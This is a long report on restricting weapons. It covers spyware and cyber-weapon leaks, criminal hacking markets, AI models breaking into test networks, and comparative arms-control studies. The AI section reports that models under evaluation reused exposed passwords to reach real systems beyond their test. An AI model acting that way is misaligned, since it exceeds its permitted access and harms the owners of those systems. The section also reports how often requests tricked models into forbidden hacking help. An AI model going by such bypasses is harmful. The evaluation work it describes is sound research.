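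The United States has taken the strongest measures. In November 2021 it put NSO and another Israeli company, Candiru, on a list that restricts their access to American technology. In March 2023 President Biden barred federal agencies from using spyware that threatened national security or that foreign governments had used for repression. A year later the Treasury imposed financial sanctions on people and companies behind Predator, a rival to NSO's Pegasus. The pressure had some effect, since NSO had trouble paying its debts after 2021, but researchers kept finding new Predator customers.

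American policy has since softened. In 2025 the immigration enforcement agency revived a contract with Paragon, another spyware company founded in Israel, and in December the Treasury lifted its sanctions on three people it had linked to Predator. A federal judge was tougher in October 2025, when she ordered NSO to stop targeting WhatsApp users, but she also cut the punitive damages it owed from $167 million to $4 million.

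Britain and France began a separate effort, the Pall Mall Process, in February 2024. It produced a voluntary code of practice in April 2025, which more than twenty governments initially supported, but Israel was not among them. The supporters promised to control exports of hacking tools and to supervise their own use of them. The code allows governments to keep buying these tools rather than banning them.

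### How state tools escaped

Even a government that never sells its tools may lose control of them. Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium at Natanz. Smeets explains in the Hear This Idea interview that its makers built a copy of the plant, with centrifuges that had belonged to Libya, and tested the code on it repeatedly. The damage looked random, and Iran fired some of its scientists for incompetence.

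In 2010 Stuxnet spread beyond Natanz, and security companies found it. Symantec counted about 100,000 infected computers by that September, roughly 60 per cent of them in Iran. It did little harm elsewhere because it acted only on equipment set up like that at Natanz. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, estimated that Stuxnet had destroyed up to 1,000 centrifuges.

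Anyone could now study the code, but the more immediate lesson for Iran may have been that such attacks were possible. In August 2012, hackers linked to Iran wiped the data from about 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco, by the company's count. According to an NSA memo that Edward Snowden later leaked, Iran had learned from a similar attack on its own oil industry.

The NSA lost far more in 2016 and 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing the agency's hacking tools in August 2016, and nobody has publicly established who they were. In April 2017 they released EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Microsoft had issued a fix the month before, but many people had not installed it.

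WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread between computers on 12 May 2017, locking files and demanding payment. Europol, the EU's police agency, counted more than 200,000 victims in at least 150 countries within days. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea. Cyence, a company that models cyber risks for insurers, estimated that losses could reach $4 billion. The British health department estimated its own costs at £92 million, and hospitals cancelled about 19,000 appointments.

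NotPetya followed on 27 June. Russian military intelligence hid it in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, and it spread from there to companies around the world. Microsoft at first counted 12,500 affected machines in Ukraine and found infections in 64 other countries. The total was far higher. The chairman of the Danish shipping company Maersk later said his firm alone had to reinstall 45,000 computers.

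The usual figure for NotPetya's damage is $10 billion. It comes from Tom Bossert, a former White House adviser, who confirmed it to Wired in 2018. The losses Wired listed for six large companies add up to about $2.3 billion, so most of the total is an estimate of what everyone else lost. The leak was not responsible for all of the damage, because NotPetya also stole passwords, which let it reach computers whose owners had installed Microsoft's fix.

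Cyber weapons can spread without a leak. Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese group had been using versions of NSA tools since March 2016, before the Shadow Brokers published anything. The group had probably captured them during an NSA attack.

### Do tools or organisations matter more?

These cases support the view that leaks and vendors are giving advanced capabilities to almost everyone. WannaCry is close to an experiment because the attackers used it both with and without a leaked exploit, EternalBlue. Symantec found that they had used a nearly identical version in a few attacks earlier in 2017, before they added the exploit. That version had to spread with stolen passwords and infected few organisations. The exploit turned WannaCry from a minor crime into a worldwide emergency.

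In *No Shortcuts*, Smeets takes the opposite view, that a state's people and organisation matter more than its tools. He reports that more than 40 states have announced military cyber commands, but few seem to carry out attacks. Nakayama (2023), reviewing the book, names the United States, Russia, China, Iran and North Korea as the active ones. Besides programmers, a command needs lawyers, people who know the target's language and equipment, and somewhere to test its code. Zero-days matter less than outsiders suppose. Rob Joyce, who ran the NSA's hacking unit, said that a persistent attacker would get into any large network without them. Jason Healey of Columbia University concluded in a 2016 study that the US government was keeping only dozens of new zero-days a year.

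Allies give little help either. In *Why NATO Countries Don't Share Cyber Weapons*, Smeets expects that new cyber commands will have to manage largely alone. Sharing is risky because if one country uses a tool carelessly and a victim discovers it, every country that relies on the same flaw may no longer be able to exploit it.

The small number of active states does not prove that the others lack the ability. Smeets himself says that some commands, including those of Germany and the Netherlands, need a parliamentary mandate and cannot operate in peacetime. He argues that this weakens them, because skilled people leave if they never get to do the work. It is therefore hard to tell whether law or lack of skill explains their inactivity.

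The two sides are also partly describing different kinds of attack. Stuxnet destroyed particular machines and left others alone, and it took a large organisation years to build. WannaCry took much less work, but its makers could not control it. A British researcher stopped most of the spread by registering a web address that the program checked, and the attackers collected only about $140,000. A leaked tool seems to be enough to cause widespread damage but not to achieve a precise military result.

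Spyware is the hardest case for Smeets's argument, because the vendor supplies the organisation along with the tool. Google reported in 2024 that spyware vendors were behind 35 of the 72 zero-days that attackers were known to have used against its products since 2014. For a fee, a vendor finds flaws for its customers and replaces exploits that stop working when Google fixes those flaws. But governments can regulate a vendor, because it has an address, employees and a bank account, whereas nobody could recall EternalBlue once it was public.

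Most of Smeets's evidence also predates AI systems that can do much of a skilled attacker's work. At the time, an attacker without skilled people had to hire them or buy from someone who had them.

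## Criminal markets for hacking tools and the arrival of AI, 2005–2026

Since the mid-2000s, criminals who cannot break into computers themselves have been able to hire people who can, or buy their tools, on online markets. Some of the early trade was open. In December 2005 someone tried to auction details of a flaw in Microsoft Excel on eBay, which removed the listing. Much of the trade later moved to private forums and the dark web, which people can reach only with special software such as Tor. Tor, which journalists and dissidents also use, passes traffic through several volunteers' computers so that no single computer can link a visitor to a site.

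Governments restrict the trade mainly through criminal law. The Budapest Convention of 2001 requires its members to outlaw the sale of hacking tools for criminal use, but Russia, where several of the most successful gangs operate, has never joined it. Police in other countries therefore do most of the enforcement.

### How the markets work

Buyers and sellers on these markets usually do not know each other's names, and they cannot go to court if a deal goes wrong. Instead, for a commission, the market's administrators hold the buyer's money in escrow until the goods arrive, settle disputes, and publish customers' ratings of each seller. Private forums may also require existing members to vouch for new ones. All this depends on the administrators being honest. In March 2015 the administrators of Evolution, then one of the largest markets, vanished with about $12 million of their customers'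 money.

*Markets for Cybercrime Tools and Stolen Data* (Ablon, Libicki and Golay, 2014), an early study by RAND, an American research institute, drew on interviews with more than two dozen experts. It described a hierarchy with administrators at the top, followed by technical specialists, then brokers and sellers, and finally the people who move stolen money. RAND's summary, *Black Markets for Hackers Are Increasingly Sophisticated, Specialized and Maturing* (2014), predicted that attackers would outpace defenders and that hacking for hire would grow, though the experts disagreed about which products would spread. Interviews are a good way to learn how a market is organised, but they are a poor measure of its sales. Juniper Networks, which makes security equipment, sponsored the study.

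Many developers lease their programs instead of selling them. *Malware Finances and Operations* (2023) describes this arrangement for programs that steal passwords from infected computers. The developers keep changing the program so that antivirus software does not recognise it, and their customers use it to steal the passwords.

Ransomware gangs divide the work in a similar way. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and most gangs now also copy the files and threaten to publish them. The gang's core members write the software and run the website where they name their victims. "Affiliates" break into victims' networks, sometimes using access bought from another specialist, and keep most of the ransom. At LockBit, for several years the most active gang, affiliates kept about 80 per cent. Reputation matters here as well, because victims will pay only if they believe the gang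 will unlock their files and delete its copies.

The gangs also restrict themselves in some ways. Many Russian-speaking gangs do not attack organisations in Russia and neighbouring countries, where the police mostly leave them alone if they attack only targets elsewhere. In May 2021 an affiliate of a gang called DarkSide attacked Colonial Pipeline, which shut down the largest fuel pipeline on the American east coast for several days. Some of the main Russian-language forums then banned advertisements for ransomware to avoid attention. The ban had little effect because gangs kept recruiting privately or in vaguer terms. The rule against attacking Russian targets has held much better, probably because the police are likely to pursue gangs that break it.

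### What criminals could buy

Many experts feared that a beginner would soon be able to assemble a whole attack from parts, as if from a "cybercrime IKEA", according to TU Delft's *Cybercriminals don't simply buy their technology off the shelf*. Van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Plug and Prey?* by studying six years of sales on eight dark-web markets, from Silk Road, which opened in 2011, to AlphaBay, which closed in 2017. They listed the components that each main type of cybercrime needs and looked for sellers of each one.

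Most of the components were on sale somewhere, but the choice was narrow and sales were often small. Services for turning stolen money into cash earned the most. The researchers estimated that sales of cybercrime goods totaled at least $15 million over the six years. Ordinary consumers spent about $7 million of that on things like hacked Netflix accounts. Criminals spent the other $8 million or so on goods and services for their own crimes, which is little more than $1 million a year across all eight markets.

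These figures show that the open dark-web markets were not arming large numbers of new attackers. The researchers did not measure private forums, where the more capable sellers tend to work. Later work by van Wegberg's group found that a few professional sellers made most of the money and offered a wide range of products, according to Delta, the Delft university newspaper. Van Wegberg thinks the police should concentrate on these sellers, but notes that detectives usually depend on a suspect making a mistake.

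### How long a zero-day stays secret

The most valuable goods in this trade are zero-days, whose value depends on how long nobody else finds them. Ablon and Bogart's RAND study, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), used a private supplier's records of more than 200 exploits, covering 2002 to 2016. On average, 6.9 years passed between a flaw's private discovery and its public disclosure. A quarter of the flaws became public within about a year and a half, while another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. According to Federal Times' *New study on software vulnerabilities could be resource for policymakers* (2017), 40 per cent were still unknown to the public at the time of the study, and the supplier's experts took a median of 22 days to write a working exploit after finding a flaw.

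In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7 per cent of the supplier's flaws. If that rate stayed constant, a given flaw would have about a one in three chance of being found and disclosed within seven years.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) found a higher figure in *Taking Stock* by counting how often two or more people independently reported the same flaw to a software maker. The rate was 12.7 per cent overall and ranged from 10.8 per cent for the Chrome browser to 21.9 per cent for Android phones. For both products, more than 60 per cent of the repeat discoveries came within a month of the first disclosure.

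The two studies looked at different kinds of flaw. A supplier that wants exploits to last will choose flaws that are hard to find, while people who report flaws for a reward often search the same popular programs with the same methods. Neither study could count the flaws that criminals or foreign governments had found and kept secret, so the true rate of rediscovery is probably higher than RAND's figure. The rate matters to a government deciding whether to keep a zero-day for its own use or have it fixed. Fixing a flaw would only occasionally take a weapon away from someone else at RAND's rate, but would do so much more often at the rate for Android.

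Discovering and fixing flaws also makes it harder for attackers to find others, according to *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), which examined rewards for reporting flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers.

### Whether police action holds

The FBI closed Silk Road, the first large dark-web market, in October 2013 and arrested its founder, Ross Ulbricht. A successor with the same name opened about five weeks later. The computer scientists Kyle Soska and Nicolas Christin tracked 16 markets between 2013 and 2015 and found that total sales soon recovered, then mostly stayed between $300,000 and $500,000 a day. In November 2014 police from many countries closed the successor and several other markets. The criminologists David Décary-Hétu and Luca Giommoni found that trade recovered within about two months. Most sales were of drugs, but sellers of hacking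 tools used the same sites and could move just as easily.

In 2017 the police tried to damage trust between criminals as well as close sites. Dutch officers secretly took control of Hansa, one of the larger markets, on 20 June and kept it running. In early July the FBI and its partners closed AlphaBay, the largest market, and many of its users moved to Hansa, where the police collected their messages and delivery addresses until shutting Hansa down on 20 July. Van Wegberg and a colleague, Thijmen Verburgh, then looked for the same sellers on Dream Market, the main surviving competitor. Sellers from AlphaBay had generally kept their old names, while those from Hansa were more likely to have changed their identities and so given up the ratings they had earned. The operation did not end the trade, and a former administrator reopened AlphaBay in 2021.

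Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) led a similar operation against LockBit in February 2024. It seized the gang's servers and used LockBit's own website to embarrass it, revealing that the gang had kept data from victims who had paid. LockBit opened a new site within a week, but by May the NCA counted 69 active affiliates, down from 194, and reported that LockBit's monthly attacks in Britain had fallen by 73 per cent. The agency also named Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian whom Western police cannot arrest, as the gang's leader. LockBit released a new version of its software in September 2025.

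Affiliates can join another gang, so the total that victims pay is a better test than LockBit's own decline. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, counted $1.25 billion in ransoms in 2023 and about $814 million in 2024, a figure it later revised to $892 million. It counted about $820 million in 2025, 8 per cent less than the revised figure, although the gangs claimed about 50 per cent more victims. Chainalysis tends to raise its totals as it identifies more of the gangs' accounts, so the small fall in 2025 may disappear. The larger fall in 2024 remained after one revision. The police deserve some of the credit for it, as do victims who kept better backups and refused to pay.

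Closing a site that sells hacking tools has seldom reduced the trade for long, while exposing its users has done more lasting damage. Neither method works well against people whose own government protects them. In January 2022 Russia arrested several alleged members of REvil, a ransomware gang, at the request of the United States, but cooperation collapsed after Russia invaded Ukraine the next month.

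### AI models that break into networks

Police action against markets and gangs works partly because skilled attackers are scarce, and AI models may make them less scarce. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' hacking ability on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model must break into without human help. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, became the first to complete a range that represented a small, weakly defended company. It finished all 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours, in three of its ten attempts.

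By December two newer models had beaten a much harder range, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive research, and its designers did not plant a way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that ran to completion. GPT-5.6 Sol, released by OpenAI in July, failed every time. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Zorz, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). Both models devised and tested new methods and built their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

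Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. Automated security software protected the network, but nobody was watching it or responding. The network was also smaller than most companies', and a set-up mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the test does not show whether a model could avoid detection on a live network, or whether someone using the public version could break into a real company. However, AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", and a larger budget or a human guide might have improved them.

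Other evidence suggests that the improvement is not limited to one test. The security company Irregular, working with OpenAI, tested the models on 226 challenges involving real systems. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that during the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta used mostly basic methods, such as reusing exposed passwords, to reach real systems while their makers or outside evaluators were testing them.

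Costs are falling quickly too. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* describes a search for one critical flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. No generally available model could find the flaw in May 2026. One found it for $43 in July, and another run in September cost about $4. Xint sells AI tools for finding flaws, its test covered only one flaw, and finding a flaw is only the first step in using it. But a tenfold fall in two months would matter even if most flaws were much harder to find.

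AI companies try to keep these abilities from criminals. OpenAI tested whether its models could be tricked into giving forbidden help with hacking. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but about one request in twelve still succeeded (*Path to Astra*). Refusals also do not stop an attacker from using a different model.

### What attackers and defenders have done with AI

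Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were combining security-testing software with cheap open models, or with commercial models accessed through illegal resellers. The agency also said that none of the weaknesses they used were new, and that their tools did nothing a typical attacker could not already do (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). So far AI seems to have made ordinary attacks faster and cheaper, and the NCSC has not reported criminals carrying out anything like the original research in AISI's test.

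Defenders have used AI to find software flaws on a much larger scale. The security company VulnCheck counted more than 100,000 flaws recorded in 2026 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck says researchers found most of the 2026 flaws with the help of AI, according to *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (Loupia, 2026). *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4 per cent.

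Even if the share stays steady, attackers use twice as many flaws when the total doubles. Another count suggests a smaller increase. Cisco Talos, the security arm of the network company Cisco, found that published flaws had risen by 105 per cent in a year, while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws had risen by 37 per cent (Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks exploitation, does not calculate a share, on the grounds that more organisations can now register flaws, which raises the number on record without making software less secure. These counts can include only attacks that somebody has noticed.

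The large volume of public exploit code is also less alarming than it appears. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that VulnCheck's researchers had reviewed more than 17,800 exploits and write-ups by mid-August. AI had increased the volume, but much of the new material was fake, and the most common reason for rejecting an entry was that it contained no exploit code.

The gain to defenders is easiest to see at large software companies. Microsoft's monthly updates used to fix about 100 flaws. By Talos's count, the October 2026 update fixed 1,415. Attackers were known to have used only one of them. Each fix takes a potential weapon away from everyone who had found the flaw, including governments that were keeping it secret. If thousands of researchers are now running similar models over the same programs, they should also find the same flaws more often, and zero-days should last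 less than the seven years RAND measured. Talos expects the surge to level off once AI has worked through the old code.

But organisations still have to install the fixes. A company may need to test an update first because a faulty one could stop a factory or a hospital, while an attacker loses little if an AI agent makes a mistake. David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that differences like this mean defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers. Fixes can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. AI gives organisations that are slow to install fixes, as many of WannaCry's victims were, less time to catch up.

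## What comparative studies say makes a restriction last

Weapons, rivals and rules all differ from case to case, so a single case cannot settle why a restriction lasted. Researchers have compared weapons across several centuries, modelled the choice facing two rival governments, and classified large sets of technologies and treaties. Most agree that governments are slow to give up useful weapons and distrust promises they cannot check. They disagree about which of these obstacles matters more, and about whether rules should limit what states own or what they do.

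### Which weapons resist regulation

The legal scholar Sean Watts has drawn six criteria from the history of weapons law. As Scharre and Lamberth summarise them, a weapon is harder to regulate if it is effective, if armed forces already rely on it, or if military hospitals can treat the wounds it causes. Public notoriety makes regulation easier. Novelty can make it easier or harder, since governments tried to restrict air attack when it was new but refused to ban the submarine. Powerful states often want to suppress a weapon that threatens the existing order, but Watts thinks they rarely succeed.

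Rebecca Crootof, also a legal scholar, asked more narrowly what makes a ban succeed, meaning that governments adopt it and it limits the weapon's use. Her eight factors overlap with Watts's. Governments are more willing to ban a weapon that causes needless suffering or cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. They are less willing if it has proved useful in war, or if nothing else can do the same job. A narrow, clear ban works better than a vague one. An earlier treaty on the weapon may help, and so may public campaigns, though Crootof considers campaigns far from decisive. The last two factors are how many countries support the ban and which ones, since a ban achieves little if the countries that make and use the weapon stay out.

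The factors on lists like these often point in different directions, which makes an outcome easier to explain afterwards than to predict. Watts (2016), in *Autonomous weapons*, applied his criteria to autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated, and found signs of both tolerance and resistance to regulation. On balance he thought a widely ratified treaty unlikely in the near future, mainly because nobody yet knew how effective the weapons would be.

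Scharre and Lamberth reduce the lists to whether governments want a restriction and whether they can make it work. Governments want one when a weapon's horror outweighs its military value. Horror includes the suffering the weapon causes and the danger that it will start a war or upset the social order. Whether the restriction can work depends on four things: the line between what is allowed and what is banned is clear, forces can obey the rule in practice, each side can see what the other is doing, and only a few states need to cooperate.

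Scharre and Lamberth apply this framework to a table of 44 attempts at arms control, from ancient Indian rules on arrows to the cluster munitions treaty. The table supports their finding that total bans last longer than conditional ones. Three entries, the submarine rules and the 1980 CCW protocols on land mines and incendiary weapons, allow a weapon but regulate its use. Scharre and Lamberth judge the first two to be failures and the protocol on incendiary weapons a mixed success. Of the thirteen bans on use whose outcome is known, they judge nine at least largely successful. Another was short-lived, and three failed: the crossbow ban, the 1899 declaration on gas shells and the 1907 rule on bombing. All three failed bans had gaps, since the crossbow ban protected only Christians, the declaration covered only projectiles, and the bombing rule covered only undefended towns.

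Some successful agreements do have complicated rules. The treaties on land mines and cluster munitions look like total bans because their drafters put the exceptions into the definitions of the weapons. American and Soviet negotiators also agreed on very detailed limits. Scharre and Lamberth point out that only two countries had to accept them, and that they applied in peacetime, when a commander has less reason to stretch them.

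Their other main finding is that an agreement's legal form has little or no effect on whether it succeeds. Governments broke binding treaties on gas and bombing, while Scharre and Lamberth judge all six of the non-binding or unwritten arrangements in their table to be at least partly successful. One dates from the First World War, when Germany withdrew a saw-backed bayonet after reports that British and French troops were torturing and killing soldiers they caught with it. But this comparison overstates the success of informal restraint, because a failed treaty leaves a text behind and historians may never hear of an unwritten understanding that failed.

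The table, which comes from Scharre's doctoral thesis, also depends on judgements about what counts as success, some of them debatable. It lists the 1899 declaration on gas shells as a failure because armies used gas in the First World War, but it lists the general Hague ban on poison from the same period as a success. It lists Tokugawa Japan as a success based on the older view that the country gave up its guns. Several other successes, such as the ban on weapons on the moon, required governments to give up almost nothing. The table dates from 2022, before New START expired and five countries left the mine treaty.

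### When spies are enough

The world's governments spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016. Coe and Vaynman argue that two rivals that both expect an arms race could often save money by agreeing on the same outcome in advance. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman reply that a government could remove this fear by letting the other side inspect its weapons.

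To explain why governments often refuse, they model two states in a dispute. One, the arming state, can secretly work on a new weapon. The other, the monitoring state, can offer concessions, or it can respond with sanctions, an arms build-up or war. In a deal, the arming state promises not to build the weapon and receives a better settlement of the dispute in return. The deal ends if the monitoring state catches it cheating. A deal without inspectors is possible only if:

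δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλG

The symbols mean:

- **δ** (delta) is how much each state values the next period compared with the present one. It is always less than 1.
- **λ** (lambda) is the chance that one period of secret work produces the weapon.
- **τ** (tau) is the chance that the monitoring state detects work that has not yet succeeded, using only its own spies, satellites and open sources.
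- **S** is the surplus from the deal, meaning what the two states together save by avoiding the arming, arms race or war that would follow without it.
- **k** is the cost of one period of secret work.
- **G** is how much better off the arming state would be with the new weapon than if the other state caught and punished it.

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat, which is the chance of gaining G in the next period minus the cost of trying. The left-hand side is the expected punishment. The monitoring state can offer at most S as a reward for compliance, because any more would leave it worse off than no deal. The arming state loses that reward if its work succeeds, since everyone then knows about the weapon, or if the work fails but the monitoring state detects it.

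In an invented example, δ = 0.95, λ = 0.1, S = 2, k = 0.1 and G = 6. The temptation is −0.1 + (0.95 × 0.1 × 6), or 0.47. If the chance of detection is 0.1, the expected punishment is 0.95 × (0.1 + 0.09) × 2, or about 0.36. That is less than the temptation, so the arming state would cheat and no deal is possible. If the chance of detection is 0.3, the expected punishment rises to about 0.70 and the deal holds. The threshold for the chance of detection is about 0.16. It is this low because one period of secret work has only a one in ten chance of producing the weapon. If that chance doubled to λ = 0.2, the threshold would rise to about 0.43.

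Coe and Vaynman conclude from the condition that a country already skilled in nuclear technology needs closer monitoring than one that is not, because it could finish a bomb sooner. They also conclude that limiting such a country to a hundred warheads takes less monitoring than limiting it to none, because a few hidden warheads would matter less.

### What inspectors change

If spies and satellites cannot detect enough cheating, inspectors can help. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspectors learned only whether the other side was complying, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. With near-perfect monitoring, the arming state would gain nothing by cheating that it could not have gained without a deal, and a deal would save both sides the cost of competing.

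The transparency–security trade-off limits the use of inspections. Inspectors learn more than whether a state is complying, and the extra information strengthens the monitoring state in a war or an arms race. If they learn enough, the monitoring state gains more by using the information than by keeping the deal. The arming state knows this and refuses to let inspectors in. A deal with inspectors therefore needs enough access to deter cheating, but not so much that it endangers the inspected state.

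The invented example shows where the upper limit lies. With δ at 0.95, the whole dispute is worth 20 to the two states together. Suppose that without inspections a war would be worth 16 to the monitoring state and 2 to the arming state, and the fighting would destroy the remaining 2. Inspectors who raised the chance of detection to 0.3 would make a deal possible if they learned nothing else. But if what they learned made a war worth more than about 17.5 to the monitoring state, no settlement could satisfy both sides. The monitoring state would want at least what it could get by attacking, and the arming state at least what it could get by expelling the inspectors and building the weapon. Together, these amounts would total more than 20.

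Coe and Vaynman suggest ways to ease this problem. Better sensors can make inspectors unnecessary, and countries with a free press and privately owned factories have fewer secrets for an inspector to find. A neutral inspectorate could report only whether a state was complying, but both sides would have to trust it, and Iraq had good reason not to trust inspection teams that included CIA officers.

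Some of the model's assumptions did not hold in the cases this report has followed. The model assumes that each state knows exactly how well the other would do in a war, but in 1936 France greatly overestimated the German force in the Rhineland. It also assumes that the monitoring state may miss cheating but never detects cheating that isn't there. In 2002, however, the United States was convinced that Iraq had weapons programmes it had suspended. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that frequent false alarms would make deals harder to sustain. Only one state can arm in the main version of the model, but the main results still hold in their online appendix, where both can.

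The historical evidence comes from Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War. The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. The trade-off between transparency and security therefore arose in some very expensive rivalries, but their share of spending doesn't measure how often the trade-off caused attempts to limit arms to fail.

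### Telling military from civilian technology

In Coe and Vaynman's model, civilian uses of a technology matter mainly because they make cheating harder to detect. Vaynman and Volpe argue that dual use causes two separate problems. The first depends on distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use. They judge this by how the equipment looks, how it is made and deployed, and how quickly a civilian version could become a weapon. The second depends on integration, or how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspecting a widely used technology reveals a great deal that has nothing to do with the agreement.

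Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies that states have used as weapons, or to carry weapons, since the industrial revolution. They divided the technologies that changed over time into periods, which gave them 29 episodes. They rated each episode high or low on both measures, then looked at what happened when governments tried to limit the technology.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
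| **Easy to tell apart** | 2 episodes: long-range rockets from 1970 and early space technology. Few obstacles to agreement. | 16 episodes, including warships, aircraft and artillery. Agreements rely on states' own intelligence or on tightly limited inspections. |
| **Hard to tell apart** | 6 episodes, including nuclear and chemical technology. Agreements usually need intrusive inspections, but states can tolerate them. | 5 episodes: cyber weapons, drones from 2006, motor vehicles, biotechnology from 1953 and space technology from 1970. Agreements almost always fail. |

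A restriction is more likely to last if the technology has few uses, because inspections then reveal less about the rest of a country's military. The same nuclear plant can make fuel for a power station or a bomb, so only inspectors can tell which it is making. But inspecting the plant reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal their nuclear industry's secrets, but they did not raise wider military risks. They also saw that inspections would reassure Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

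The best evidence for the theory comes from space technology, which became harder to control as it changed. In the 1960s American intelligence could usually tell a scientific satellite from a weapon, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspections there. By the late 1970s spacecraft could manoeuvre and dock with each other, so a craft that could reach a satellite to repair it could also destroy it. The United States and the Soviet Union tried and failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons. Soviet negotiators wanted the limits to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans refused but struggled to find a way to prove that the shuttle was not a weapon.

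Worsening relations between the United States and the Soviet Union do not fully explain why their talks on anti-satellite weapons failed. In June 1979, while those talks were making little progress, the two countries signed SALT II, a treaty on long-range nuclear forces. The political relationship was the same in both negotiations, but the different technologies produced different results.

The classification has weaknesses. Vaynman and Volpe chose the ratings themselves, and using only "high" and "low" hides large differences. The Biological Weapons Convention is the only agreement in the category where they expect failure. They still count it as support for their theory because it had no effective verification, but that reasoning makes the theory harder to disprove. They also group together voluntary limits, terms that victors imposed on defeated countries, and export controls, which they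 acknowledge may work differently.

Vaynman and Volpe leave out semiconductors and high-performance computers because these are components or means of production, not weapons. Both would rate as widely used, with military and civilian versions that are hard to tell apart. They say that including these technologies would have made their theory look stronger, since no international agreement has limited them. This overlooks the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers some advanced chips and computers and which they would normally count as a form of arms control.

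### Counting treaties

The most recent of these studies, *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026), comes from the Alva Myrdal Centre, which studies nuclear disarmament at Uppsala University in Sweden. It sorts 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 by how the parties check compliance. At the highest level, an independent body with a right of access confirms what states report. Below that, states report on themselves and nobody checks the reports. At the next level down, they can only raise concerns with one another. Nearly 40 per cent of the agreements, or about 50, have no oversight.

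Governments made seventeen agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, New START, has now expired. Wan and colleagues conclude that the conditions for verified agreements have largely disappeared.

The analysis came out of a two-day research event, and its categories are not always clear. The article lists the SALT talks among the achievements of a period of "independent inspection", although SALT I had no inspectors. The counts also give a minor regional accord the same weight as the Chemical Weapons Convention. They cover only new agreements, so they leave out continuing work under older ones, such as the inspections of chemical plants throughout the 2000s under a treaty from the 1990s.

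Wan and colleagues see the large share of agreements without oversight as a sign of fragility. Under Coe and Vaynman's model, however, some of these agreements may not have needed oversight. The naval powers could count each other's battleships without inspectors, and armies can tell without inspectors whether an enemy is using gas on the battlefield. The 40 per cent figure probably combines agreements like these with others, such as the Biological Weapons Convention, that needed inspectors and did not get them.

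### Where the studies disagree

Watts, Crootof, and Scharre and Lamberth all treat a weapon's military value as the most important obstacle to restricting it. Coe and Vaynman's results suggest that value alone need not prevent a deal. A more useful weapon makes cheating more tempting, so it requires closer monitoring, but rivals also save more by not competing over it. The record partly supports both views. The great powers limited battleships and long-range nuclear missiles, which they valued highly, but the caps left each side with large forces, and the powers have seldom given up such weapons completely. Most of the cases Crootof and Watts consider are bans or restrictions on use, and a weapon's value is a bigger obstacle to those than to a cap.

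The studies also point towards different kinds of rule. For technologies that are both widely used and hard to tell apart, Vaynman and Volpe suggest restricting behaviour instead of possession, because other states can see the effects of an attack even if they cannot inspect the weapon, though only after the damage is done. Scharre and Lamberth's cases include many broken rules on behaviour, but those rules mostly allowed a weapon in some circumstances and forbade it in others. "No gas" also restricted only behaviour, since states could keep their stockpiles, and it held much better in the Second World War. A rule's exceptions therefore seem to matter more than whether it covers possession or use.

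Some studies disagree because they define success differently. Scharre and Lamberth count American and Soviet restraint on anti-satellite weapons as a tacit success because both countries held back for years, while Vaynman and Volpe count the case as a failure because the two countries never signed an agreement. Vaynman has also co-written two different explanations for why SALT I succeeded in 1972 after an American proposal for a missile freeze failed in 1964. Her work with Coe credits better satellites, while her work with Volpe puts more weight on changes in the rockets. In the early 1960s Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, but by 1970 missiles sat in silos and space rockets had grown much larger. Satellites improved over the same few years, so this case cannot show which change mattered more.

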